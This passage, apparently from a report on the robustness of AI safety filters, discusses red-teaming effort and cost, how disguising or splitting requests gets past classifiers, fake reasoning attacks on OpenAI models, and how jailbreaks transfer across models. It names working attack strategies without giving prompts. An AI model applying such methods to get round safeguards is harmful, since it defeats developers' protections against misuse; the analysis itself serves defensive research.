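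These times come only from people who succeeded. Red-teamers spent a total of about 1,736 hours on the final system, so an attacker of average skill should expect to need far more than 30 hours, though a skilled one may not. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, 30 hours of expert work would cost $3,000, well within the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues allow a novice. In that case, the filter protects mainly because such an expert is hard to find and because the developer has a chance to notice the attempts.

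Disguising a request to get it past a filter can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on hard science questions while it followed the kind of disguise that can get past the older filters. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one method and to 32.3% with another. A novice who can't tell right answers from wrong ones would be badly served by either. Cunningham and colleagues worry about the large difference between the two methods, because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

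Some of the change is only a shift in the kind of attack. Anthropic's first filters made simple jailbreaks much less useful, so attackers began splitting and disguising their requests. Anthropic then built a filter that checks both sides of the conversation. Outside experts still found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version of that filter, though Cunningham and colleagues report that this took substantial effort and automated tools.

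The fake reasoning attacks on OpenAI's models followed a similar course. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering them, but participants in the Gray Swan contest also used them. Of the 27 attack strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified, fake reasoning had the highest success rate. OpenAI's training has since removed most of its effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, but other companies' models don't get this protection unless their developers also train against fake reasoning.

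An attacker can also reuse one discovery against many targets. Dziemian and colleagues took the attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models. Between 44% and 81% worked, depending on the model. Attacks that had succeeded against the weak model Qwen3 VL never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Someone who does the hard work of breaking the strongest model can therefore attack most of the others with little extra effort, including those whose developers have stopped updating them.
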